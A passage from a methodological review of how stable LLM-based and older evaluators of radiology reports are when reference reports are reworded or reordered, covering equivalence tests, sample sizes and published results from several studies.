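An ordinary significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that there is no effect. If they don't, there may be no effect, or the test may have been too small to detect one. An evaluator is therefore most likely to "pass" when the tester uses few items. This caution also applies to the t-tests in ReXamine-Global.

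For the 190 sound paraphrases, the excess is 3.4 points, with a 90% confidence interval of about −0.5 to 7.2 points if chance flips and repeat changes are treated as independent. The interval includes zero, so the excess is not statistically significant. But it also includes an excess of 7 points, which could mean 14 wrong changes in every 200 reports.

Equivalence testing reverses the starting assumption. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest acceptable effect, and assumes that the true effect is at least that large. A mean score can shift up or down, so the usual method is two one-sided tests, one against each end of the range from −margin to +margin. The evaluator passes only if both tests reject. At the 5% level, this is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie inside that range. For the excess flip rate, only the upper limit matters, because it is not a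 problem if paraphrasing makes an evaluator more stable.

Weng and colleagues set a margin of 5 points beforehand as their threshold for practical importance. The evaluator in the example does not pass at that margin because the upper limit of its interval is 7.2, but it would pass with a margin of 8 points. A tester who chose the margin after seeing the interval could obtain either result, so the margin has to be fixed in advance. Its width should depend on how the verdicts will be used.

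*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) applies both kinds of test to human ratings of 250 pairs of answers. The t-tests found no significant difference between the answers in any of eight comparisons. The paper notes that this is not evidence of equivalence, so it adds an equivalence test with a margin of 0.30 on a five-point scale. All eight comparisons passed. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale and also reports results for margins of 5 and 7, for readers who would accept a larger difference.

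Some studies calculate the margin from the data instead. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin each result would satisfy, but treats it as a bound on the size of the effect, not as proof of equivalence. One of these bounds was so wide that the paper calls the result inconclusive.

Amirshahi and colleagues used a data-based margin in the largest of these tests. They took 674 human peer reviews of machine-learning papers and 4,044 rewrites by a language model, and had GPT-5-mini score both on 29 metrics meant to measure content, such as how thorough or constructive a review is. The scores shifted significantly on 23 metrics. Only 6 metrics passed the equivalence test, and the general ratings of quality were not among them. Five of the six count or score specific things in a review, such as criticisms or comments on methods, and the sixth scores how actionable the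 review's insights are.

Faulty rewrites cannot explain the largest shifts. In a check of 50 pairs, annotators judged the two versions equivalent 94% of the time. The comprehensiveness score rose by an average of 0.383 on a scale from 0 to 5. If 6% of the rewrites were faulty and caused the whole rise, each would have had to raise the score by 6.4 points, more than the scale allows. Faulty rewrites could explain smaller shifts, such as the 0.012 rise in the relevance score, if each raised the score by 0.2 points.

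The rewrites scored lower on the five metrics that compare a review with a human-written reference, and higher on most of the other metrics that shifted. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that rewriting may make a review seem less similar to the reference. If so, rewriting the reference might have a similar effect, but they did not test that.

Their margin for each metric was 0.2 times the standard deviation of the score changes, so a metric that reacts more erratically to rewriting gets a wider margin. In the 200-report example, the changes have a standard deviation of 0.33, which makes the margin 0.066. The mean shift is 0, with a 90% confidence interval of ±0.039, so the evaluator passes despite changing 22 verdicts. With about 70 items or more, any evaluator whose upward and downward changes cancel out would pass this test, however many verdicts it changed.

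The margin also affected the published count of passing metrics. In an earlier draft of *Judging a Review by its Cover*, seven metrics passed. The seventh was the relevance score, with the same average shift of 0.012 but a margin of 0.026. The final version calculates a smaller standard deviation for this score, which reduces the margin to 0.012, so it fails. *GENIE* (2026), which tests whether measures of novelty are robust to paraphrasing, uses a margin of 0.2 times the standard deviation of the original scores. That margin doesn't grow when the scores change erratically, but it still depends on how varied the candidates are. A margin stated in points or percentages and chosen for its practical meaning avoids both problems.

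### How many items to test

If no verdict changes in n independent items, the true flip rate may still be above zero. When the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no flips is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper limit of p ≈ 3/n. With no flips in 100 items, the upper limit is about 3%, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300 items with no flips.

This rule is most useful for rare, serious failures, such as an evaluator that no longer detects a missed pneumothorax after the reference is reworded. It is less useful for the overall flip rate, because chance will usually cause some flips. If 4% of verdicts flip when the same input is repeated, the probability of seeing no flips in 200 items is about 0.03%.

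The number of items an equivalence test needs depends on how close the evaluator is to the margin. Suppose the margin is 5 points and the repeat baseline is 4%. If wording has no effect, about 190 items give an 80% chance of passing. If the true excess is 3.4 points, as in the example, it takes about 2,500 items to get the same chance. An evaluator that fails a 200-item test may therefore still be within the margin, but too close to it for 200 items to show that.

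These calculations assume that the items are independent. In the ReXVal dataset, each reference is compared with four candidates, so one awkward paraphrase could change four verdicts. If no verdict flipped in its 200 pairs, the upper limit on the flip rate would be 1.5% if the pairs were independent, but 6% (3 divided by the 50 references) if the four verdicts for each reference always flipped together. Testers can account for this by resampling whole studies, with all their candidates and paraphrases, when they calculate confidence intervals.

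Paraphrasing each reference several times creates the same difficulty. For m variants of each of n items, the effective number of comparisons is roughly

n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where r is the correlation between flips on variants of the same item. With 200 items, five variants and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 comparisons are worth about 333 independent ones. Extra variants help the tester find out which wordings cause trouble, but new studies usually do more to narrow the overall estimate.

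Models from the same company may share weaknesses, which makes it harder to draw conclusions about evaluators in general. The 25 models in *JudgeSense* come from eight companies. The effect of rewording clearly exceeded 2 points on all four tasks when the analysis treated the models as independent, but only on accuracy and coherence when it grouped them by company. A hospital that tests a single evaluator doesn't face this problem, but it can't assume that its result holds for another model.

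### Average and worst case

With several variants per reference, the tester can report the average flip rate over all variants, or the share of items on which at least one variant changes the verdict. These two numbers can differ widely. Suppose each reference has five paraphrases and the average flip rate is 7.4%. If the same items flip on every paraphrase, 7.4% of items have at least one changed verdict. If the flips are spread independently, the share is 1 − (1 − 0.074)⁵, or about 32%.

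The average estimates how often one typical rewording changes the verdict. The worst-case share shows how many verdicts depend on which of the five wordings the radiologist used, which matters more if a single wrong verdict could harm a patient. But chance inflates this share too. If a repeat grading changes the verdict 4% of the time and these changes are independent, at least one of five repeat gradings would differ from the original on about 18% of the items. The worst-case share therefore needs its own baseline, from the same number of repeat gradings as there are variants.

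Averaging over different kinds of rewording can also hide a weakness. Weng and colleagues found an average excess of 3.5 points for DeepSeek-V3.2, but the excess was only 0.6 points for replacing words with synonyms and 9.1 for moving the policy's exceptions to the front. Testers who reword references should likewise report results for reordering, synonyms, syntax changes and house style separately. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, so testers should use new items to retest the kind of rewording that looks worst before concluding that the evaluator has a particular problem with it.

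## Results for reordered and paraphrased references

The most direct evidence about altered references comes from two 2024 experiments with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which much stronger models have since replaced. One experiment shuffled the findings in the reference, and the other rewrote references from six hospitals in a single style. Both tested FineRadScore, the evaluator that returns line-by-line corrections, and three of its creators also worked on the second experiment. Later work covers newer models, but most of it alters the candidate rather than the reference, or uses measures that don't prompt a language model.

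### Shuffled findings

Huang and colleagues started from chest X-ray reports, most of them written by AI models. Radiologists corrected these line by line, changing as little as possible, and the corrected versions became the references. The ReFiSco-v1 dataset covers 100 X-ray studies with two reports each, and the older ReFiSco-v0 covers 60 studies with several reports each. Huang and colleagues tested whether FineRadScore chose the same type of correction for each line as the radiologist, once with the reference findings in their original order and once with them shuffled.

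The design isolates the effect of order well. Any line the radiologist didn't change still appears word for word in the shuffled reference, so the evaluator only has to find it. However, Huang and colleagues don't mention keeping dependent sentences together, so shuffling may have changed the meaning of a few references.

The table shows how often the evaluator made the radiologist's choice. Insertions count per report and the other choices per line.

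| Radiologist's choice | GPT-4, original order | GPT-4, shuffled | Opus, original order | Opus, shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReFiSco-v1: leave alone | 94.9% | 92.9% | 90.9% | 80.4% |
| ReFiSco-v1: delete | 80.6% | 82.5% | 97.4% | 95.1% |
| ReFiSco-v1: rewrite | 86.8% | 91.6% | 94.0% | 92.8% |
| ReFiSco-v1: insert | 68.8% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 95.8% |
| ReFiSco-v0: leave alone | 91.2% | 86.2% | 73.4% | 61.6% |
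| ReFiSco-v0: delete | 68.9% | 68.9% | 88.5% | 89.3% |
| ReFiSco-v0: rewrite | 87.1% | 86.6% | 91.8% | 92.2% |
| ReFiSco-v0: insert | 72.2% | 62.0% | 94.9% | 88.6% |

The lines that needed no change show the effect of order most clearly. After shuffling, GPT-4's score on these lines fell by 2 percentage points in one dataset and 5 in the other, ReFiSco-v0, while Opus's fell by 10.5 and 12. The ReFiSco-v0 percentages are consistent with a total of 680 such lines, so shuffling led GPT-4 to correct a net 34 more lines that were already right, and Opus 80 more. Huang and colleagues graded the original order only once, so chance may explain part of GPT-4's drop.

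The other rows are harder to interpret. GPT-4 often rewrote a line in one step where the radiologist deleted it and inserted a new one, so its score for insertions partly reflects whether it made a correction in one step or two. That score rose by 11 points after shuffling in one dataset and fell by 10 in the other. Neither model inserted a line into any report where the radiologist had inserted none.

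Opus found more of the real errors than GPT-4 in every row, but it also "corrected" more lines that were already right, even before shuffling. GPT-4's verdicts may therefore be stable partly because it tends to flag fewer lines as wrong.

Severity grades barely changed. On a 0-to-4 scale, the average distance between FineRadScore's worst grade for a report and the radiologist's rose from 0.84 to 0.89 on ReFiSco-v1 and from 0.62 to 0.67 on ReFiSco-v0.

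### Paraphrasing caused more needless corrections

Huang and colleagues also ran a simpler test in which the candidate and the reference had the same content, so no corrections were needed.

| Relation between the two texts | GPT-4, corrections per report | Opus, corrections per report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical | 0 | 0 |
| One is a shuffled version of the other | 0.03 | 0.315 |
| One is a paraphrase of the other | 0.75 | 3.5 |

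If the shuffled test used all 200 reports in ReFiSco-v1, GPT-4 made 6 needless corrections and Opus made 63. With paraphrasing, GPT-4's figure was 25 times as high and Opus's was 11 times as high, although both models were instructed to ignore differences of style. This test is also better evidence about paraphrased references than most tests of paraphrased candidates are, because an ideal evaluator would return no corrections whichever of the two equivalent texts was the reference.

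The models gave most of the needless corrections the mildest grade, "not actionable", which carries a 1-point penalty. If the hospital adds up the penalties, Opus's corrections to a faultless paraphrase total at least 3.5 points on average, more than the 3 points for describing an effusion on the wrong side. If the hospital counts only the worst grade, the total penalty is 1 point, provided that all the corrections are graded non-actionable.

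In the line-by-line test, Huang and colleagues paraphrased some of the ReFiSco-v1 candidates. GPT-4 then left 72.3% of the correct lines alone and Opus 51.1%, compared with 94.9% and 90.9% for unaltered candidates. The comparison is loose because the figures for unaltered candidates come from the whole dataset, and Huang and colleagues don't say how many reports they paraphrased. The lower percentages fit a sample of only 47 lines, of which GPT-4 left 34 alone and Opus 24. Even with so few lines, the 95% confidence intervals reach no higher than about 83% and 65%, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the drop unless the chosen reports were unusually hard.

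Huang and colleagues also applied GPT-4's corrections to each candidate and compared the outcome with the reference using RadGraph-F1, which measures the overlap in medical terms and the relations between them. The score was 0.94 with both the original and the shuffled order, but 0.69 after paraphrasing. RadGraph-F1 is very sensitive to wording, so some of the drop may come from the change in wording itself, and it does not show how many of the corrections were wrong.

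### References from six hospitals

In ReXamine-Global, Banerjee and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite 40 reference reports from each hospital in a single style. They then had GPT-4 produce each candidate by altering a few lines of the rewritten report, with instructions to keep the other lines exactly the same. Each candidate therefore had two references, the hospital's original and GPT-4's rewrite, and an evaluator unaffected by style would give the same score with both.

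The candidate shares most of its sentences with the rewritten reference and may share hardly any with the original. This contrast is more extreme than in ordinary use, where no reference would be a near-copy of the candidate.

At all six hospitals, six older measures gave significantly higher scores with the rewritten references, which resembled the candidates, than with the originals. BLEU-2, which counts shared words and word pairs, averaged 0.20 with the original references and 0.71 with the rewritten ones. RadGraph-F1 rose from 0.42 to 0.68. In one pair of reports, the outline of the heart and the structures around it was "normal" in the reference and within "the acceptable range" in the candidate. RadGraph-F1 extracted different keywords from the two descriptions and scored them as a poor match.

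The seventh measure was FineRadScore with GPT-4, which Banerjee and colleagues simplified to the number of lines needing correction. It did not change significantly at any hospital. The table gives the average number of lines it flagged and its correlation with physicians' error counts.

| Hospital's country | Lines flagged, original reference | Lines flagged, rewritten reference | Correlation, original reference | Correlation, rewritten reference |
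| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australia | 4.15 | 3.92 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Lebanon | 3.73 | 3.65 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Taiwan | 4.80 | 4.47 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.60 | 3.33 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| United States | 4.88 | 4.58 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Germany | 4.60 | 4.35 | 0.34 | 0.69 |

The correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.60 with the original references and from 0.52 to 0.78 with the rewritten ones. Banerjee and colleagues write that the correlation rose at every site, but their detailed results show a fall from 0.60 to 0.52 in Saudi Arabia. With 40 reports, a correlation of 0.60 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.35 to 0.77, so that fall and some of the rises could easily be due to chance.

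The largest rise was in Germany, where the originals were machine translations with phrases that GPT-4 had to interpret. FineRadScore may have had trouble with the odd wording, or GPT-4 may have misinterpreted it and changed the content. In the second case, the candidate also contained the changed content, and FineRadScore was right to flag it when comparing the candidate with the original. Banerjee and colleagues assumed that each candidate had the same number of errors against both references, but they acknowledge that GPT-4 may occasionally have added or removed errors.

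### What 40 reports per hospital can detect

The finding that FineRadScore did not change significantly is weaker than it sounds. Banerjee and colleagues used paired t-tests, which divide the average change by its standard error:

t = d / (s / √n)

Here d is the average change in score, s is the standard deviation of the changes, and n is the number of reports. They ran 42 tests, one for each of seven measures at each of six hospitals. To limit false alarms, they divided the usual 5% significance level by 42, which leaves about 0.12% per test. At that level, with 40 reports, t has to reach about 3.5, so the average change has to be at least 3.5/√40, or about 0.55 standard deviations.

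The published averages and t-values imply that s was about 1.4 lines for FineRadScore. A hospital's average had to move by about 0.8 lines to be statistically significant, and the true effect had to be about one line for the test to detect it four times out of five. FineRadScore flagged about four lines per report, so the test could have missed a change of nearly a fifth in that number.

Dividing the significance level by 42 is sensible when the claim is that style affects a measure, but it makes a claim of no effect easier to support. The correction didn't change the result for FineRadScore, whose largest t-value was 1.5, below the 2.0 required for a single test at the 5% level.

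However, all six averages moved in the same direction, which would happen about 3% of the time if style had no effect. Combining the six t-values, which average 1.07, gives a p-value of about 0.01. This combined test was unplanned, so it is only suggestive evidence of a small effect, about a quarter of a line. The 90% confidence interval over all 240 reports runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.4 lines, so FineRadScore would pass an equivalence test with a margin of half a line.

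The number of flagged lines changed much more in individual reports than it did on average. If the changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.4 lines, about seven in ten reports had a different number of flagged lines when the reference changed. Some of these changes must be due to chance, but it is impossible to tell how many without repeat gradings. This variation is probably acceptable for a research group comparing the average quality of two report generators, but it is more worrying for a hospital that uses the count to decide which drafts a radiologist rechecks.

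### Older measures on CT and spine reports

Two studies from 2026 extend the comparison beyond chest X-rays, but only one includes an evaluator built on a generative language model. In *CTest-Metric*, Sharma and colleagues compared the average scores of chest CT reports from seven models before and after rephrasing. The word-overlap measures and BERTScore fell by 1% to 49%, depending on the measure and the model. Changes in F1-RadGraph ranged from −42% to +69%. The two measures that changed least were GREEN, which is the language-model evaluator, and CRG, which only compares which abnormalities each report mentions.

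These percentages can make small changes look large. A score that rises from 0.05 to 0.08 has gone up by 60%, but only by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The percentages are also averages, so they don't show that GREEN kept its verdicts on individual reports.

A second module inserted errors into the reference reports and compared the results with the untouched versions. GREEN's score fell by 0.08 with one error, 0.13 with two and 0.61 with many. The first drop is about what the formula should give for a report with 12 findings, where turning one finding into a significant error lowers the score from 1 to 11/12. Two errors should then have lowered the score by 0.17, so GREEN may have missed some of them or classed them as insignificant.

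The third module shows that a measure can be steady under rephrasing and still disagree with experts. For each of the seven models, Sharma and colleagues picked the 25 reports on which the measures disagreed most, and clinical experts rated all 175. GREEN's correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.70, while CRG's was negative. CRG's scores hardly change under rephrasing because it ignores nearly everything except the list of abnormalities, but this means it also ignores details that the experts cared about.

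In *Beyond Fluency*, Palau, Vogt and colleagues (2026) used fixed rules to alter reference reports for spine MRI, then scored each altered version against its original. They rescaled the scores so that an identical report got 100 and a string of random words got 0. Replacing words with synonyms and reversing negations each lowered BERTScore by 6.6%. Moving findings to the wrong level of the spine lowered it by 5.3%, less than superficial changes such as adding a standard opening, which lowered it by 11.5%.

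The experiment did not include a language model as evaluator, so it mainly confirms that older measures are a poor substitute for one. It also shows how hard it is to sort alterations by meaning. Exchanging "disc bulge" and "disc herniation" is a clinically significant error in the main text, but the supplement lists the same exchange among substitutions that preserve the diagnosis. One of the supposedly harmless standard phrases, "No additional significant abnormalities are identified", is a medical claim that the original report may not have made. An evaluator that penalized this phrase would look oversensitive, even though it had read the report correctly.

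### Newer models and harmless changes

*Beyond Scalar Scores* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to updating the 2024 results. It tests several models from late 2025 on the 200 clinically insignificant changes in the ReEvalMed dataset, with the altered report as the candidate. One version of the evaluator listed the differences and graded their importance in a single step, while the other listed them first and then graded each one separately. The table shows how often the evaluator correctly treated the change as insignificant.

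| Model | One step | Two steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.5% | 69.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.0% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.5% | 79.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most tolerant of the three models with one procedure and the least tolerant with the other, so a hospital has to test the exact prompt and procedure it plans to use.

Lu and colleagues also ran FineRadScore with GPT-5.1, ignoring non-actionable corrections and counting an error only if its grade was 2 or higher. FineRadScore still flagged such an error in 31.5% of the harmless changes, so discarding the mildest corrections would not have solved the problem that Huang and colleagues found.

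These figures probably overstate how much the evaluators react to wording, since some of the 200 changes add or drop a minor fact. The published rule also counts a change as tolerated only if the evaluator lists at least one insignificant difference. The rule doesn't cover an evaluator that lists no differences, which would be the best response to a pure paraphrase.

*AgentsEval* (2026) describes an evaluator that divides its work among several language-model agents. The paper compares scores for three paraphrased versions of each radiology report with scores for a version containing three errors. Conventional measures often penalised the paraphrases and sometimes failed to single out the version with errors. The results appear as curves smoothed over 15 reports at a time, which show general trends but hide changes in individual verdicts.

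### Translation and other fields

Outside medicine, tests that alter the reference seem to be rare. The closest example is in machine translation. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) corrupted human reference translations in seven ways, using 705 short passages for each of three language pairs (English into German, Chinese and Korean). None of the five measures that used the reference was a prompted language model. The two most recent, xCOMET and MetricX, are neural networks trained to predict human ratings of translations.

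Most of the seven changes were meant to damage the reference, but two largely kept its meaning. One scrambled or deleted characters within words, and the other translated the reference into another language. Both can be compared with a change that reversed a negation.

| Change to the reference | Average drop in xCOMET score | Average drop in MetricX score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scrambled or missing characters | 0.33 | 8.1 |
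| Same passage in another language | 0.18 | 0.8 |
| Reversed negation | 0.07 | 1.2 |

Typing errors in the reference lowered a translation's score four to seven times as much as a reversed negation did. The typing errors were severe, affecting 30%, 60% or 90% of the reference, but the translation itself had not changed. MetricX did much better when the reference was in another language, which is an extreme form of paraphrase. Kim and colleagues count this as a weakness because they want a measure to reject a reference in the wrong language, but it is a strength for someone who wants verdicts to depend on meaning alone.

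Their most striking result is that replacing the names in a reference with other names raised the scores of 98% of translations on chrF, a measure of shared character sequences. The average rise was 43 points out of 100. This is hard to believe, because a wrong name in the reference should make a correct translation match it less well. The altered references probably differed from the originals in some other way, or the calculation contains a mistake. The same doubt applies to their finding that swapping names reversed the order of up to 8 of 36 pairs of translation systems.

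Other translation studies removed the reference. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash graded translations with and without a reference, and its correlation with human ratings changed by less than 0.07. *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) measured agreement with human judgments on five aspects of a translation, such as fidelity and naturalness. Kendall's tau was 0.02 to 0.05 higher with the reference.

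In translation evaluation, removing the reference makes so little difference to agreement that rewording it would probably make even less. This reasoning doesn't apply to radiology, because an evaluator that compares two reports without seeing the image has only the reference to go by, while a translation evaluator can also read the source text.

Zhang's question-answering experiment did not paraphrase the references either. None of these experiments tested how a prompted language model grades summaries or legal answers against reworded references.

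### Paraphrased responses outside medicine

Two further experiments outside medicine paraphrased the text being graded. Dev and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, tested four models as judges. The table shows how often the judges gave the expected verdict on three of their benchmarks, averaged over the four models. PERSUADE contains student essays scored from 1 to 6. HarmBench and FORTRESS contain answers to dangerous requests, for which the judges mainly answered yes or no. The layout tests changed only blank lines, spaces or indentation.

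| Version of the response | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identical copy | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Changed layout, three tests | 35.0–52.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 72.5–82.5% |

Paraphrasing did less harm than layout changes on the essays and HarmBench, but more on FORTRESS. These comparisons are shaky because the measure depends both on whether a judge is consistent and on whether it agrees with the expected score in the first place. On the essays (top row), judges gave the expected score to paraphrases far more often than to exact copies, which can't be an effect of the wording.

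Dev and colleagues also selected only ten items from each of these benchmarks, so one essay can move a judge's result by 10 points. The lowest result for paraphrased essays is 40% in their text but 50% in an appendix table, a difference of one essay. If a judge gives the expected score to six of ten essays, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 26% to 88%. The 26-point gap between copies and paraphrases on FORTRESS is the clearest sign of an effect and is worth testing on a larger sample.

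*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) used a larger sample. The judges had to find the step where an AI system's work went wrong, and another model paraphrased the reasoning at that step in 285 records. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 61.1% to 62.5% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 58.6% to 58.9%. As a control, paraphrasing the step before the error lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by 1.8 points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 0.4 points. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, so paraphrasing had no detectable effect on overall accuracy in this task.

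### The experiments compared

Only the first and third rows of the table give results for a prompted language model when the reference was reordered or rewritten in a way meant to keep its meaning.

| Study | What it altered | Items | What moved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huang and colleagues, shuffling | Order of findings in the reference | 160 X-ray studies | Correct lines left alone: GPT-4 down 2 to 5 points, Opus down 10.5 to 12 |
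| Huang and colleagues, paraphrasing | Wording of the candidate | Part of ReFiSco-v1, probably 47 correct lines | Correct lines left alone: 72.3% for GPT-4, 51.1% for Opus |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Style of the reference | 240 reports, 40 per hospital | Six older measures at every hospital; FineRadScore by about a quarter of a line on average |
| Sharma and colleagues, rephrasing | Wording of the candidate | CT reports from seven models | Word overlap and F1-RadGraph most; GREEN and CRG least |
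| Sharma and colleagues, errors | Content of the reference | CT reports with one, two or many errors | GREEN down 0.08, 0.13 and 0.61 |
| Palau and colleagues | Wording and content of the reference | Lumbar spine MRI reports | BERTScore down 6.6% for both synonyms and reversed negations |
| Lu and colleagues | Insignificant details and wording of the candidate | 200 pairs of reports | Models tolerated 42.5% to 84% of the changes, depending on model and procedure |
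| Kim and colleagues | Spelling, language and content of the reference | 705 passages per language pair | Typing errors cost more than reversed negations |
| Dev and colleagues | Wording and layout of the response | About ten per test | No consistent pattern across benchmarks |
| *Auditing Failure Attribution* | Wording of the judged reasoning | 285 records | Accuracy up 1.4 and 0.4 points, within chance |

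## Checking that the evaluator still reacts to real differences

An evaluator may keep its verdict when a reference is paraphrased because the meaning is unchanged, or because its verdicts don't respond to changes in meaning. To tell which, a tester needs references that are reworded just as heavily but differ in content, such as a paraphrased medical report that also moves an effusion from the left side to the right.

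### Building a matched test

The tester starts with an original reference and a reordered or paraphrased version that experts have approved, then introduces the same small error in meaning into a copy of each. This gives four references, two with the error and two without.

Unless harmful and harmless edits change similar amounts of text, an evaluator can tell them apart by the amount of change alone. Dev and colleagues' software tests harmful changes by rewriting a response until it clearly breaks the grading rule, while its layout tests leave every word unchanged. An evaluator that reacted only to the amount of new wording could pass both tests.

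| Change | Example | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Side | "left effusion" → "right effusion" | Another sentence still mentions the left |
| Negation | "No pneumothorax" → "There is a pneumothorax" | The Impression still describes a normal chest |
| Size | "8-mm nodule" → "18-mm nodule" | A smaller change might not affect follow-up |
| Certainty | "may represent pneumonia" → "represents pneumonia" | Experts disagree about whether it matters |
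| Omission | Delete "There is a nodule in the right lung" | "It has grown" loses its subject |

A simple program can make some of these changes. The one in *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) swaps "left" and "right" in conclusions that contain either word. A rule like this leaves the rest of the text unchanged, whereas a language model may also tidy the neighbouring sentences.

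If a report gives the side twice, the program has to change both mentions. Otherwise the reference contradicts itself, which is a different error and may be easier to spot. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) altered one sentence in Wikipedia articles and asked seven language models to rate how similar the two versions were, from 0 to 100. When they surrounded the altered sentence with text from an unrelated article, the scores rose in 19 of 21 combinations of model and alteration, by up to 9.7 points. One explanation they offer is that the altered sentence had conflicted with its original surroundings, which made the change look worse.

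The two reworded references, one with the error and one without, should also have the affected sentence in the same position. In the same experiment, GPT-4o and Gemma 4 penalised some alterations 5 to 6 points more in the first half of a text than in the second, while GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no such effect.

Experts then have to confirm that each change matters. The CT benchmark of Corbière and colleagues showed that the designer's intention is a poor guide to this, and its radiologists disagreed more about which errors were significant than about which existed. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had better results with single edits to scientific claims. Three annotators compared the two versions of each claim without knowing which had been edited, and decided whether one claimed more than the other. The majority agreed with the intended direction for 246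 of 288 edits, but for only 26 of the 45 edits that turned a single observation into a general property.

The supposedly harmless edits also failed. When Chen and colleagues had a model lengthen sentences with filler, it added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something the evidence doesn't show. For 67% of the first 46 lengthened sentences, most annotators thought the meaning had changed. Revising the prompt three times did not solve the problem, but a program that searched for such phrases reduced the share to 11%.

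### A two-by-two example

In this example, the candidate is an exact copy of the original reference. The good evaluator uses GREEN's formula, which divides the number of matches by the sum of matches and significant errors. One bad evaluator measures word overlap as an F1 score that counts every word. The other is a language model that detects the wrong side only when the rest of the wording is familiar.

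| Reference | Wording | Meaning | Good evaluator | Word overlap | Misses reworded errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Heart size is normal. There is a small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." | Same | Same | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "No pneumothorax. The left pleural space contains a small amount of fluid. The heart is normal in size." | Changed | Same | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| First reference with "right" for "left" | Same | Changed | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
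| Second reference with "right" for "left" | Changed | Changed | 0.67 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

With the good evaluator, the error lowers the score by 0.33 in either wording, and the rewording doesn't lower it at all. With word overlap, the error lowers the score by about 0.07 and the rewording by about 0.35, so a harmless paraphrase scores well below a reference with the fluid on the wrong side.

The last evaluator shows why the fourth reference is necessary. It passes an ordinary invariance test, which compares the first two rows, and an ordinary sensitivity test, which compares the first and third. Only comparing the second and fourth rows reveals that it misses the error once the wording changes. Such an evaluator would be dangerous in a hospital, where the candidate and the reference seldom use the same wording.

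A candidate copied from the original reference also gives the original wording an advantage. Repeating the test with a candidate copied from the paraphrase, or with one worded independently of both, shows whether the result depends on that advantage.

### Two rates instead of one score

Chen and colleagues summarise an evaluator with two numbers. S is the share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same, and R is the share of meaningful edits after which it changes. An evaluator that never changes its verdict (S = 1, R = 0) and one that changes it after any edit (S = 0, R = 1) both average 0.5, so the average doesn't distinguish them. A high R also means little by itself, since an evaluator that changed 90% of its verdicts at random would have an R of 0.9.

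Chen and colleagues tested seven models that judged whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. On average S was 0.945 and R was 0.319, so the judges ignored nearly all the harmless edits but also about two-thirds of the meaningful ones. R was low partly because of the cut-offs the researchers used to convert the judges' graded scores into verdicts. They compared the judges at cut-offs where S was at least 0.90, and more sensitive cut-offs would have raised R and lowered S. Comparing evaluators at a similar S is fairer than comparing them at their default settings, because an evaluator that just objects more often can seem better at detecting meaningful edits.

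| Edit to the claim | Verdicts that changed | Should the verdict change? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger quantifier | 44.5% | Yes |
| Removed condition | 37.9% | Yes |
| Added intensifier | 23.5% | Yes |
| Removed hedge | 21.0% | Yes |
| Reordered clauses | 8.4% | No |
| Changed register | 5.3% | No |
| Changed format | 2.9% | No |

The judges missed nearly four out of five removed hedges, although the human annotators agreed on hedges almost as well as on the other edits. Aksoy and colleagues found that all seven of their models penalised a negation more than a changed name, and a changed name more than a swap of "and" and "or". A sensitivity test made up mostly of reversed negations would therefore overstate an evaluator's sensitivity. Testers should report R separately for each kind of change, particularly because paraphrasing models often alter certainty.

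### ReEvalMed and its two averages

ReEvalMed, a dataset by Li and colleagues, is the most detailed attempt to test both properties in radiology. It has 400 pairs, built from 50 reports in MIMIC-CXR and 20 in ReXVal. Each pair matches a report with a rewrite that omits a fact, invents one or states one inaccurately. The errors cover twelve aspects of a report. For location, severity, description and comparison with earlier scans, each of the three error types has ten pairs with a clinically significant error and ten with an insignificant one, which gives 240 pairs. The other eight aspects each have ten pairs of each kind, which gives the remaining 160. Each pair comes with a written explanation.

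Li and colleagues define an evaluator's discriminative score as its average score on the significant errors, where lower is better. Its robustness score is its average on the insignificant errors, where higher is better. A good evaluator should have a large gap between the two. Of the evaluators in the table, only GREEN is built on a generative language model. CheXbert compares labels for 14 chest conditions, RaTEScore compares medical terms, and AlignScore estimates whether one text supports the other.

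| Evaluator | Average on significant errors | Average on insignificant errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CheXbert | 87.7 | 90.4 |
| GREEN | 74.3 | 74.8 |
| BERTScore | 97.3 | 93.0 |
| AlignScore | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| RaTEScore | 89.2 | 76.4 |
| METEOR | 89.4 | 70.2 |
| ROUGE-L | 87.9 | 66.0 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 81.4 | 58.6 |
| BLEU | 78.5 | 41.9 |

Seven of the nine evaluators gave higher average scores to the serious errors than to the harmless changes. GREEN's two averages were nearly equal, with confidence intervals of about 71 to 78 and 71 to 79 (95% intervals, if the published ones use the usual level).

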